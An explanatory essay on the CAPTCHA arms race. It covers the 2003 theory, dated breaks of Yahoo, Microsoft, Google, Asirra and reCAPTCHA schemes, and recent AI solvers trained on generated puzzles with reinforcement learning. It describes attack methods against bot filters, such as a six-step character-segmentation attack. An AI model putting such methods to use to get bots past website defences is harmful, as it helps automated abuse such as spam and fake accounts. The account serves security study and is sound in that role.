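# What the CAPTCHA arms race shows about tests that humans pass and machines fail

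## What is a CAPTCHA, and what gap does it rely on?

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, and that most people pass but computer programs are meant to fail. Websites use CAPTCHAs to protect things that somebody might want to automate, such as opening free e-mail accounts, buying tickets, or voting in online polls. In the most familiar version, the visitor types a few warped letters shown on the screen. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a human judge questions a person and a machine over a text link and tries to work out which is which, whereas in a CAPTCHA the judge is a computer.

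The first such tests date from 1997. Since then, attackers have worked to close the gap in ability between people and machines, and designers have worked to reopen it. CAPTCHAs therefore provide a long public record of what happens to a defence that depends on people outperforming machines that learn.

### Bots and the first filters

The harm comes from volume. One person who opens one free e-mail account costs the provider almost nothing, but a program (a bot) can open thousands a minute and use them to send spam. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), the paper that gave these tests their theory, also describes an online poll that bots distorted. In November 1999 the website Slashdot asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science, and it recorded their network addresses to prevent anyone from voting more than once. Students at Carnegie Mellon still wrote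 a program that voted for their school thousands of times. Students at MIT responded with their own program, and MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while every other school received fewer than 1,000.

*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) lists the three most common uses of CAPTCHAs at the time as e-mail sign-up, access to resources such as ticket sales and domain-name look-ups, and protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. Scraping, the bulk copying of a site's contents, was also a concern from the start. Since 1994, a convention had let websites post a file asking robots to keep out, but the robots' operators could ignore it.

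The idea of using a test to admit only humans goes back to Naor's unpublished manuscript *Verification of a human in the loop*, which ramimac.me's *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (2023) dates to 1996. Naor proposed that a web service give each visitor a problem that humans find easy but that the best known programs fail a "non-negligible fraction" of the time. His candidates included clicking on an animal's eye in a picture and working out what the word "it" refers to in a sentence.

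Two teams soon filed patents on similar ideas. Eran Reshef, Gili Raanan and Eilon Solan based theirs, *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, on what they called "human advantage" in sensory and cognitive skills. Mark Lillibridge, Martin Abadi, Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder wanted to stop site owners from using bots to submit pages in bulk to the search engine AltaVista to raise their rankings. In their patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, the server picks random characters, draws them in random fonts, stretches and rotates them, lays them over a confusing background such as a maze, and gives the visitor a few minutes to type them. Broder told Baird and Popat that bogus submissions fell by more than 95%, as they report in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (2002).

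The word CAPTCHA came out of a separate effort. In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon that bots were joining Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise and to collect personal details. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer there, took up the problem with his student Luis von Ahn, and with Nicholas Hopper and John Langford. In a 2003 paper, they defined what had until then been a useful trick.

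### The definitions of 2003

Von Ahn and colleagues observed that nobody can prove that no program can pass a test that humans pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes. So they borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers usually cannot prove outright that a code is unbreakable, so they choose a problem that experts have failed to solve, such as factoring a very large number, and prove that anyone who breaks the code has solved that problem. The 2003 paper uses an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence instead, and builds up to the definition of a CAPTCHA as follows.

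- The success of a person or program on a test V is the probability that V accepts them. The test-taker may know everything about V except the random numbers that V draws on that occasion.
- V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population has success greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people would pass more than nine times in ten. Only measurement can establish this, and the answer may differ between groups: colour-blind people will do badly on a test that turns on colour.
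- An AI problem is a set of instances, a probability distribution for drawing them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to solve it. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within running time τ, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.
- V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if any program with success above η on V could serve as a working part in a solution to some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

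So α and β set a minimum for how well people do on the test, and η sets a maximum for how well programs do, which holds only as long as the AI problem stays unsolved.

MATCHA, one of the paper's own designs, shows how a program that passes a test can be used to solve the underlying problem. The visitor sees two pictures and says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. To identify a distorted picture using a program that does this well, someone can pair the picture with every original in the database, run the program on each pair, and choose at random among the originals for which it answers "yes". This provably finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)), where N is the number of originals and η is the program's success rate on the test. With 1,000 originals, even a program that succeeds 99% of the time gives a guarantee of only about 4.7%, compared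 with 0.1% for a blind guess among equally likely originals.

The hardness assumption is weaker than it looks. "Hard" means that no current program can solve the problem and experts do not see how to write one, so a problem that is hard now may not stay hard. The authors conceded that many AI researchers expect every such problem to be solved eventually, but replied that factoring may be solved too. However, a cryptographer who fears that an adversary can factor 1,024-bit numbers can move to 2,048-bit numbers. Key length is a security parameter, a setting that increases the attacker's work far faster than the honest user's, and the authors acknowledged that AI problems have no such parameter.

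The paper instead repeats the test. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row one time in a hundred. Repetition also fails more people, since a visitor who passes 90% of single tests passes two in a row only 81% of the time. The paper addresses this by using more rounds and allowing some failures, which can in principle distinguish people from programs almost with certainty, provided people have any advantage at all. However, the number of rounds needed generally grows as 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between their success rates, so halving the gap gives the visitor about four times as many puzzles.

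### What makes a usable test

A machine must therefore be able to generate and grade a CAPTCHA, and people must be able to pass it.

The first two seem to conflict with the purpose. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) describes the paradox that a CAPTCHA must set and mark tests that it cannot pass itself. The program gets around this by starting with the answer. It picks a word, draws it, and distorts the drawing. The distortion is easy to apply but hard to undo, and the program grades a response by comparing it with the original word. Many hard AI problems are unsuitable for CAPTCHAs because nobody can generate instances and answers automatically. Reading comprehension was one in 2003, because a program good enough to write sensible paragraphs for the test would probably have been good enough to recognise them.

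People must be able to pass a CAPTCHA quickly and without much annoyance. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002) reported that Manber held back the full version of the Carnegie Mellon team's word test because he feared it would drive away real customers. Yahoo used a simplified version with a single word. Websites often choose an easier test for this reason, even when a harder one would be better in theory.

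The P in CAPTCHA stands for "Public", meaning that the code and the data should be open to everyone, including attackers, with only the random numbers hidden. The 2003 paper gives the example of a test that draws paragraphs from a large secret book, mixes them with machine-written ones, and asks which make sense. It might work well until somebody obtained the book and beat the test without any advance in AI. Blum also told Robinson that every puzzle an attacker solves reveals a little of the database, so the designer may as well publish it and rely entirely on the puzzle being hard.

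CAPTCHA designs, called schemes, take many forms. In text schemes, visitors identify distorted words or letters. The Carnegie Mellon test, Gimpy, shows seven overlapping words, and the visitor has to identify any three. *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, introduced a variant that uses words from scanned books that text-recognition software had failed to read, so that visitors help to digitise the books. In image schemes, visitors identify what a set of pictures has in common, tell cats from dogs, or pick the squares of a street photograph that contain a given object. Sound schemes play distorted speech for people who cannot see the pictures. Pattern schemes such as Bongo, from the same Carnegie Mellon group, show two sets of shapes, and the visitor decides which set a new shape belongs to. In interactive schemes, visitors drag a slider or, in an example from a radio interview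 by Simon (2024), move the right pictures into place to plant a garden. Behavioural schemes, which include the later versions of Google's reCAPTCHA, score the visitor's device and behaviour in the background and show a puzzle only when the score looks risky.

Behavioural schemes fit the 2003 definition badly. They may not set a task, so visitors don't have to do anything better than a program can.

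### Who wins when a CAPTCHA breaks

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes the test as a "win-win situation". Either no program passes and websites can tell people from bots, or a program passes and somebody has solved a useful problem in AI. The hope was that security researchers, and even malicious programmers, would advance the field. But the second outcome helps AI research while leaving the website unprotected until it finds another test.

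In the autumn of 2002, Jitendra Malik and Greg Mori at Berkeley wrote a program that could read Yahoo's version of Gimpy, and it drew both reactions. Robinson (2002) reports in *Up to the Challenge* that Blum was delighted. Manber was pleased as an academic, but said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

Whether beating a CAPTCHA advances AI depends on how it is beaten. There was no formal proof that beating the Yahoo scheme would solve a general problem, so an attacker might have exploited some quirk of its fonts or backgrounds. Malik and Mori happened to use a general technique for recognising objects in clutter, and Blum was particularly grateful for that. Robinson also described a related weakness in picture tests. Once the database is public, an attacker can match a distorted copy to a known original without understanding what the picture shows, which can be far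 easier than the problem the designer had in mind.

### The human–machine gap

A CAPTCHA relies on the human–machine gap, which is the human pass rate on a test, h, minus the pass rate of the best available program, m. If people pass a scheme 90% of the time and the best program passes 5% of the time, the gap is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Both rates apply only to a particular scheme at a particular date. A large gap doesn't guarantee protection, because a bot that passes 5% of the time can keep trying until it gets through unless the website limits attempts.

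A solver is whatever answers CAPTCHAs on behalf of an automated client. It is usually a program, but it can be a paid person. Manber told Robinson in 2002 that some companies seemed to be using people. A learning attacker is one whose solver improves by using examples and the results of its own attempts.

Suppose that attackers work on the scheme above until m reaches 0.60, which cuts the gap from 0.85 to 0.30. The website then switches to a new scheme. In a stable equilibrium, each new scheme restores the gap to 0.85 and attackers wear it down again, so a chart of the gap over time looks like a saw with teeth of equal height. The recovery can shrink because solvers carry over some of their skill, so that m starts higher on each new scheme. It can also shrink because new schemes are harder for people. If the designer pushes m back to 0.05 with distortions so severe that people pass only 70%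 of the time, the gap recovers only to 0.65. Or each scheme might restore the full gap but last a shorter time than the one before, until designers cannot invent replacements fast enough.

In the early years there were plausible reasons to expect CAPTCHAs to keep pace with the programs that solved them. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that when a program solves the current problems, the website can switch to different ones. They also noted that breaking a CAPTCHA tomorrow does not harm a sign-up completed today, whereas encrypted messages may have to stay secret for years. In the spring of 2002, before his own success, Malik thought that building a dedicated solver for each puzzle was feasible but a waste of effort, because a simple change to the puzzle would defeat it. Baird and Popat judged the gap between human and machine vision to be wide and "only slowly narrowing", because few if any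 vision systems had combined high accuracy, full automation and the versatility to handle many kinds of image.

Malik's argument assumes that a solver stays as its author wrote it, so a redesign makes the solver useless. The argument is much weaker against an attacker that learns, because every new scheme gives it more examples to learn from. By November, Malik himself doubted that anyone could easily design a character-reading test that would stay unbroken for long. Blum had never counted on a permanent gap. "I personally don't believe there is anything of an intellectual nature" that people can do and computers cannot, he had told Robinson that April.

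## How quickly did machines catch up from 2003 to 2024?

Programs beat most of the schemes researchers tested, some within a year of launch and others only after about five years. Their pass rates rose unevenly because websites repaired or replaced their schemes, and attackers then often did much worse on the new version until somebody improved the solver. The work needed to attack each new scheme fell more consistently.

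### Reading a word through clutter

*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes programs that read Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy, the one-word version that Yahoo used. The first program starts from a clean picture of each of the 26 letters. For points along a letter's outline, it stores a rough description of where the rest of the outline lies and which way it runs. It then takes a few dozen points along the edges in a puzzle and finds stored points with similar surroundings, which gives 5 to 30 guesses about which letter is where. The program joins neighbouring guesses into strings and discards any string not among the 561 words in the CAPTCHA's dictionary. It scores the remaining few by how well their letters fit the picture after some bending. It found the right word in 158 of 191 puzzles, or 83%.

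In Gimpy, words overlap in pairs, and even a person often can't read a patch the size of one letter. A second program therefore matches whole words. It shortlists words by their first or last two letters, which tend to be the clearest, and then compares each candidate with the picture. This raised the pass rate on EZ-Gimpy to 92%. On Gimpy, the program passed 33% of 24 puzzles. With so few puzzles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 53%. Mori and Malik still judged Gimpy useless as a filter, because a bot could flood a website with thousands of requests. They did not measure how often people pass.

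Carnegie Mellon had published the code that generates the puzzles, so they could make as many test pictures as they liked. The short dictionary also helped. A year later, Moy and colleagues (2004), in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, reported success rates of 99% on EZ-Gimpy and 78% on Gimpy-r, a variant with four letters.

### Machines overtake people on single characters

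To read a text puzzle, a program must find where each character sits (segmentation) and work out which character it is (recognition). Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, trained neural networks on characters from real websites' puzzles, with a separate network for each scheme. They found that most schemes relied on recognition alone for their difficulty, because a program could easily separate the characters. Their success rates ranged from 4.89% to 66.2%, according to Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*.

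Chellapilla, Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft then compared people and machines on recognition alone. For *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, they showed 44 employees of a large software company distorted characters, each in its own box. They gave the same task to a neural network, trained on 90,000 characters for each of seven experiments, and it did as well as people or better in all seven. The difference was largest when small ripples distorted a character's strokes or thin lines crossed it. At the strongest ripple setting, the network still recognised more than 96% of characters, while people did poorly even at the setting below that.

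The experiments used one font and 31 characters, and their hardest settings went well beyond what a website could expect visitors to read. At milder settings, both people and the network were nearly always right, so the result does not show that people were failing real puzzles. It does show that by 2005 a designer gained almost nothing by making characters harder to recognize, since any distortion strong enough to cause the network errors would cause people at least as many. The paper concluded that the next schemes would have to make characters hard to separate.

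### Six rules against Microsoft's puzzle

Microsoft already had a scheme that tried to do this. It had introduced the first version at Hotmail, its e-mail service, in 2002 and had revised it repeatedly since. Each puzzle showed eight capital letters and digits among random arcs, which the designers hoped a program would mistake for parts of characters. They wanted automated scripts to succeed in no more than 0.01% of attempts.

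Yan and El Ahmad collected 100 of these puzzles in the summer of 2007, looked for patterns, and wrote a program that separates the characters as follows.

1. Turn the picture into pure black and white, and fill any crack one pixel wide that an arc has cut through a character.
2. Cut the picture wherever a column of pixels contains no ink, which gives several chunks.
3. Flood every connected patch of ink with its own colour. Each colour then marks one object, which may be a character, an arc, or several of these stuck together.
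4. Delete the arcs. They tend to contain little ink and to lie near the border or off the line of text, and they never enclose a hole as an A, a B or an 8 does.
5. Count the objects. If fewer than eight remain, some characters must be joined, and the widest chunks are the likeliest places.
6. Slice the joined characters into pieces of equal width.

On 500 fresh puzzles, the program separated all eight characters 92% of the time, in about 80 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Yan and El Ahmad estimated the pass rate for the whole puzzle without running a recogniser on the separated characters. They assumed a neural network would read each character correctly 95% of the time, which gives a pass rate of 0.92 × 0.95⁸, or about 61%. The estimate would be about 40% if the network read 90% of characters correctly, and about 85% if it read 99%. They thought 95% was conservative, because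 the characters in the live puzzles were less distorted than those in the earlier experiments.

Even the lowest of these figures is thousands of times the designers' target of 0.01%. A program that can reliably separate the characters in an eight-character CAPTCHA will exceed that target unless it misreads more than two-thirds of the characters, and in 2005 neural networks misread almost none.

Yan and El Ahmad's program does not learn. It depends on facts they noticed about the puzzles, above all that each one has exactly eight characters. Malik argued in 2002 that a simple change to the puzzle would defeat this kind of solver. Yan and El Ahmad suggested such changes, including crowding the characters together until they touch.

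A variant of the attack separated the characters in about 77% of puzzles from an older Yahoo scheme, for an estimated pass rate of about 60%. In March 2008 Yahoo replaced that scheme with one that had tighter spacing and a varying number of characters. By the time the paper appeared that October, an attack could separate the characters in 33.4% of the new puzzles, for an estimated pass rate of about 26%. The number of characters could be guessed from the width of the text. The redesign more than halved the estimated pass rate but left it far too high to keep bots out. On Google's scheme, the original attack separated the characters in 12 of 100 puzzles, for an estimated pass rate of 8.7%. Google appears to have fixed the weakness before the paper went to press.

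### Cats and dogs

Other tests used photographs instead of text. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed a test that shows 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asks the visitor to pick out the cats. The animal-adoption site Petfinder supplied the three million pictures. In the designers' user studies, people solved 99.6% of the puzzles within 30 seconds. The designers expected a computer to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving a puzzle unless machine vision improved dramatically.

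A year later, Golle (2008) did much better in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, using a standard classifier trained on the colours and textures in 13,000 labelled photographs. It told cats from dogs 82.7% of the time. A puzzle requires 12 right answers in a row, so the pass rate was 10.3%. Golle notes that Asirra's designers had estimated a rate of 0.2% for attacks by machine vision, which is the fair comparison. The figure of 1 in 54,000 cannot be the success rate for unlimited random guessing at 12 pictures, because that would succeed once in 4,096 attempts on average.

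Asirra was in trouble even though humans passed 99.6% of the time and machines 10.3%, a gap of 89 percentage points. A bot that passes one puzzle in ten needs about ten attempts per account, and Golle advised against using Asirra without further safeguards. His classifier relied on colour and texture, without a concept of what makes an animal a cat. This improved its accuracy on each picture only modestly, but the gains multiplied over 12 pictures, making its pass rate about fifty times the designers' estimate.

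### One tool for many schemes

By 2011 attackers no longer had to start from scratch with every website. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, built a tool called Decaptcha and tested it on 15 schemes from popular websites. The tool cleans up the picture, splits it into characters, tidies the pieces, recognises them, and then corrects the answer, for instance with a spelling checker where the puzzle uses real words. The recogniser learns from 500 puzzles already solved by people, which takes about 20 seconds on a desktop computer. The researchers still had to write the segmentation methods and choose which to use for each puzzle, but the methods could be reused, and Decaptcha beat seven schemes without any new algorithm.

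"Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses" counted a scheme as broken if at least 1% of the answers from its tool, Decaptcha, were right. Microsoft's target was stricter, allowing programs a success rate of only 0.01%. Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 schemes. It got 70% of its answers right on the games company Blizzard's scheme, 43% on eBay's, and 5% on the Chinese search engine Baidu's. It could not detect where one digit ended and the next began in eBay's puzzles, but there were always six digits of roughly equal width, so it cut each puzzle into six equal parts. These percentages count only the puzzles that Decaptcha answered. It answered about 75% of Blizzard's, so its pass rate there falls to about 53% if skipped puzzles count as failures.

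Decaptcha solved 0% of the CAPTCHAs from Google's scheme and from the text version of reCAPTCHA, which Google also ran. Both schemes pressed the characters together and varied their number and width, so the tool could not reliably separate them. Bursztein and colleagues wrote that Google's scheme had stayed unbroken for more than four years. That slightly overstates its record, since Yan and El Ahmad had estimated a success rate of 8.7% against it in 2008, but Decaptcha's failure suggests that Google's repair worked.

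The repair did not protect text puzzles for long. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) argued that hand-made segmentation had kept earlier solvers from being general. Most prominent schemes had come to rely on touching characters, which no general method could yet segment. The paper proposed a generic solver for text puzzles. By that year, automated tools were reading distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Google shut down the text version of reCAPTCHA in 2018.

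### Ready-made vision

Google released reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014. It often asks for a single click on a box, and adds a picture grid if the visitor looks suspicious. The grids restored the advantage humans had lost on text CAPTCHAs, but by 2016 a program could pass 70.78% of the grids, taking 19 seconds each.

Unlike the attack on Microsoft's scheme, that attack relied on image-recognition software that other companies had already developed for purposes unrelated to CAPTCHAs. The attackers sent the photographs to general image-annotation services, which return a list of words describing each picture, and added information from Google's own reverse image search. This software did the hard part, recognising ordinary objects in ordinary photographs. The attackers' own classifier then only had to compare the lists and pick out the pictures whose contents matched. The same attackers also used their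 system against a picture test at Facebook.

### How people did in 2023

Most papers on breaking CAPTCHAs measure only how well programs do. Searles and colleagues measured how well people do, using live puzzles from commercial providers and websites. They looked at 200 of the most visited websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them and distorted text on only 14. They then paid 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types. For comparison, they collected the best results for programs from published research.

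On reCAPTCHA's image grids, people were right 81% of the time and took 15 to 26 seconds on average, while the best published program was right 85% of the time and took 17.5 seconds. On hCaptcha, a competing service with picture puzzles, people scored between 71% and 81% depending on the difficulty setting, while a program scored 98%, which was 17 to 27 percentage points higher. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and the fastest program took less than one second.

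Two of the human figures may not measure accuracy well. The team did not know the right answers to the text puzzles, so it gave each puzzle to three people and counted how often at least two agreed. Agreement ran from 50% for partly covered text to 84% for simple text, and averaged 65%. It rose to 85% when the team ignored capitalization, so much of the apparent failure came from differences in capitalization. For the version of reCAPTCHA that asks only for a click, Searles and colleagues give a human accuracy of 71% to 85%, against 100% for a program. But 85% and 71% are also the shares of participants whom Google let through with a click under the easy and hard settings, respectively. The accuracy figures therefore seem to reflect how often Google asked for a second test, not how often people made mistakes. The comparisons for image grids and hCaptcha are sounder, though the people and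 the programs still worked on different puzzles in different years.

### The dated record

The table lists the breaks in order of publication. "Per challenge" means the program answered a complete puzzle correctly. The human figures from 2011 are optimistic estimates, because nobody knew the true answers to those puzzles. Searles and colleagues compiled their machine figures from other teams' results.

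| Scheme | In use from | Result published | Machine success | Human success | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy, one word | by 2002 | 2003, Mori and Malik | 92% per challenge | not measured | 26 letter pictures (for the 83% version) |
| Gimpy, three words | Yahoo held it back | 2003, Mori and Malik | 33% per challenge | not measured | not given |
| EZ-Gimpy, one word | by 2002 | 2004, Moy and colleagues | 99% per challenge | not given | not given |
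| Single characters, strongest ripples | laboratory only | 2005, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* | over 96% per character | poor, exact figure not given | 90,000 characters |
| Microsoft text | 2002, later revised | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | about 61% per challenge, estimated | not measured | 100 puzzles, studied by hand |
| Yahoo text, older scheme | before 2008 | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | about 60% per challenge, estimated | not measured | 100 puzzles, studied by hand |
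| Yahoo text, new scheme | March 2008 | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | about 26% per challenge, estimated | not measured | not given |
| Google text | by 2007 | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | 8.7% per challenge, estimated | not measured | none beyond the Microsoft attack |
| Asirra, cats and dogs | 2007 | 2008, Golle | 82.7% per image, 10.3% per challenge | 99.6% per challenge | 13,000 images |
| Blizzard text | by 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 70% of challenges answered | 89–95% | 500 puzzles |
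| eBay text | by 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 43% of challenges answered | 93% | 500 puzzles |
| Baidu text | by 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 5% of challenges answered | 90–93% | 500 puzzles |
| reCAPTCHA text | by 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 0% | 72–75% | 500 puzzles |
| Distorted text | various | by 2014, compiled by Searles and colleagues | 99.8% | 50–84% agreement, in 2023 | not given |
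| reCAPTCHA v2 image grids | 2014 | 2016 | 70.78% per challenge | not given | ready-made image recognisers |
| reCAPTCHA v2 image grids | 2014 | by 2023, compiled by Searles and colleagues | 85% | 81% | not given |
| hCaptcha | by 2023 | by 2023, compiled by Searles and colleagues | 98% | 71–81% | not given |

### Did the gap shrink steadily?

Later rows don't tend to show higher machine success than earlier ones. The rate for whole puzzles goes from 99% in 2004 to between 8.7% and 61% in 2008, and from 0% on one scheme in 2011 to 99.8% on distorted text by 2014. Results also varied widely between schemes in the same year. In 2011, the same tool attacked Blizzard's scheme and Baidu's, and the gap was about 20 percentage points on the first and more than 85 on the second. A trend drawn from two or three of these results could therefore have almost any slope, depending on which schemes were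 chosen.

Following one operator at a time gives a fairer picture than the table, which mixes easy schemes with hard ones. Mori and Malik broke Yahoo's one-word test, Yan and El Ahmad broke its later scheme, and the replacement for that scheme was partly broken within months. Google's text scheme had a weakness in 2007, which Google fixed in 2008, and the scheme resisted the best general tool of 2011. Google's text version of reCAPTCHA also resisted that tool, and was later replaced by picture grids, which worked for perhaps two years. Both histories show the saw-toothed pattern, in which a new design reopens the gap between humans and machines until it is broken, but the size of the gap varied. Yahoo's 2008 redesign lowered the estimated machine success rate only to 26%, whereas Google's repair lowered it to zero for several years.

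It is not clear that machines broke new schemes faster over time. Microsoft's scheme lasted about five years, from 2002 to 2007. Asirra lasted about a year from 2007, and Yahoo's new text scheme lasted at most seven months in 2008. Google's text scheme and the picture grids of 2014 then lasted longer than either of those two. Five or six intervals are too few to establish a trend, and their starting dates are uncertain, because Microsoft kept revising its scheme and Yan and El Ahmad attacked only the latest version. The evidence fits a constant interval with wide variation as well as it fits a slowly falling one.

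Once an ability stopped separating people from machines, it never did so again. After networks could read single distorted characters as well as people, no later designer could build a scheme on that skill alone. The same was true of separating characters once solvers had learned to read text whose characters touch. To reopen the gap, designers therefore had to draw on a different human ability or make the puzzle harder for people too. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) already saw this happening in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*.

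Attackers also needed to do less work. In 2004, attacking a new scheme required training a new network, and in 2007 it required studying 100 puzzles and inventing rules. In 2011, 500 solved examples and an existing toolbox were often enough, and by 2016 an attacker could rely on a general image service for most of the skill needed. Decaptcha took 15,000 lines of code, but most of that had to be written only once.

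### What the published record misses

Researchers publish breaks far more readily than failures. The two success rates of zero that Bursztein and colleagues reported are unusual, and they were published only because the same paper reported 13 successes. Nobody knows how many teams tried to break other schemes and gave up. The table therefore makes CAPTCHAs look weaker than a random sample of attacks would.

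A published break gives the latest date by which a scheme had failed, but the scheme may have failed earlier. Microsoft learned of the weakness in its scheme in September 2007 and asked Yan and El Ahmad to keep it confidential, which they did until April 2008. Criminals have no reason to publish. In February 2008 a security firm analysed a bot that was opening Microsoft e-mail accounts and passing the test 30% to 35% of the time. The bot sent each puzzle to a remote server for the answer, and Yan and El Ahmad could not tell whether a program or a paid person was solving the puzzles there. A Russian group claimed a success rate of about 35% on Yahoo's older scheme but gave no technical details.

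Laboratory success rates can also overstate or understate how well an attack would work on a live website. A researcher can test a saved collection of puzzles as often as she likes, while a live website can limit attempts from one address or change the puzzle when it detects an attack. But an attacker can also skip puzzles that look hard and ask for new ones, so the answers he submits may be right more often than the average for all puzzles would suggest.

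The human rates exclude people who give up. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants, or 30%, quit before the end, even though they were being paid. Participants who met the puzzles while creating an account were 120% more likely to quit than those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. Counting those who quit as failures would lower the human pass rate and narrow the gap further, though some may have left because the forms were long.

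Several schemes failed while people still passed them far more often than machines did, because a scheme stops protecting a website at a much lower pass rate than most of those in the table. A bot that passes 10.3% of the time, as Golle's program did, gets through about 103 times in 1,000 attempts. A bot at the 1% threshold of 2011 gets through about ten times in 1,000, and one at Microsoft's target of 0.01% gets through about once in 10,000.

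## Why does an attacker that learns close the gap?

A website that uses a CAPTCHA gives each visitor a new puzzle and then reveals whether the answer was right. An attacker can therefore train a program on an endless supply of puzzles, with feedback on each answer. The designer can't simply withhold the puzzles or the feedback, because the website needs new puzzles for new visitors and has to let in those who solve them. Meanwhile, the general AI models that attackers can build on keep improving, while people's ability to solve the puzzles stays about the same.

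### Exercises without limit

Anyone who has a CAPTCHA's generator, or can write a similar one, can produce labelled examples with almost no effort. Mori and Malik had the generator for Gimpy. Researchers now write their own generators for many kinds of puzzle at once and use the output to train vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

*CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight kinds of puzzle found on commercial services or in earlier test collections, such as clicking icons in a given order, adding up the numbers on dice, and dragging a slider into place. The researchers' generator produced 16,000 training puzzles without hand labelling. They showed a model worked solutions to half of these, after which it solved 68.1% of a separate set of 1,600. They then let it attempt the other half and rewarded it for doing well, a method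 called reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate to 82.9%.

Practice on generated puzzles helps an attacker only if it carries over to real ones. Wang and colleagues mixed screenshots of real CAPTCHAs with generated ones and asked 50 volunteers to tell them apart. The volunteers were right 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. But puzzles that look alike may not be equally hard, so the solver's accuracy on real puzzles is more informative. It solved 71 of 100 screenshots from live websites, so its true success rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. This test covered only the visual part of the task, because solving a screenshot involves no check of the visitor's device or behaviour.

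Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 50,000 puzzles of 20 kinds for *CaptchaArena*. They ran the puzzles on their own server and used an image generator to draw most of the pictures. Training a model on worked solutions to 12,000 of the puzzles raised its success rate on test puzzles from 11.4% to 70.5%. Two people solved 94.1% of the same test puzzles.

The starting figure of 11.4% makes the improvement look larger than it was. Most of the puzzles require the solver to press a submit button, and before training the model usually didn't press it. On the four kinds that submit automatically, the model already solved 56.6%, and training raised this to about 82%. The worked solutions did make the model better at solving puzzles, but much of the total gain came from learning to submit its answers.

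Zhang and colleagues list four other collections made for training CAPTCHA solvers, each with between 16,000 and 370,000 examples. An attacker therefore does not need the website's own generator, so keeping the generator's code secret protects the site less than it once did.

### The verdict as a training signal

In each attempt at a CAPTCHA, the website receives an answer and whatever it can observe about the visitor's device and behaviour, while the visitor receives a puzzle and learns whether the answer passed. An attacker who saves the puzzle, his program's answer and the result gains a confirmed example whenever the program passes. He learns less from a failure, which on a grid of pictures shows only that at least one choice was wrong.

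The verdict is valuable because a solver may have no other way to check its answer. Cryptographers call such challenges "weakly-verifiable puzzles", which Charanjit Jutla of IBM has studied.

How much a solver can learn from verdicts depends on how good it already is. Wang's and Zhang's teams both used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same puzzle several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. If every attempt scores the same, the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Suppose it makes eight attempts, each of which passes or fails. With a 1% chance of passing, all eight will fail 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), so the model learns nothing from most puzzles. With a 50% chance, all eight will have the same result less than 1% of the time.

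In both experiments, the models learned mostly from worked solutions. When Wang and colleagues skipped these and trained the model on rewards alone, it solved only 25.6% of the test puzzles. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning after the worked solutions added just 1.2 percentage points.

Rewards in a laboratory can also be more detailed than a website's pass-or-fail verdict. Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that came close. Wang and colleagues rewarded their model for marking the right regions of the picture on the two hardest kinds of puzzle, and for correct intermediate steps on others. They also ran a version without the rewards for intermediate steps, so final success was the only reward for six of the eight kinds. On those six, average success still rose from about 80% after training on the worked solutions to about 85%. A pass-or-fail verdict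 can therefore improve a solver that is already fairly good, though the model may also have learned something from the more detailed rewards on the other two kinds.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), makes a general claim about tasks of this sort. He proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that help:

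- Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

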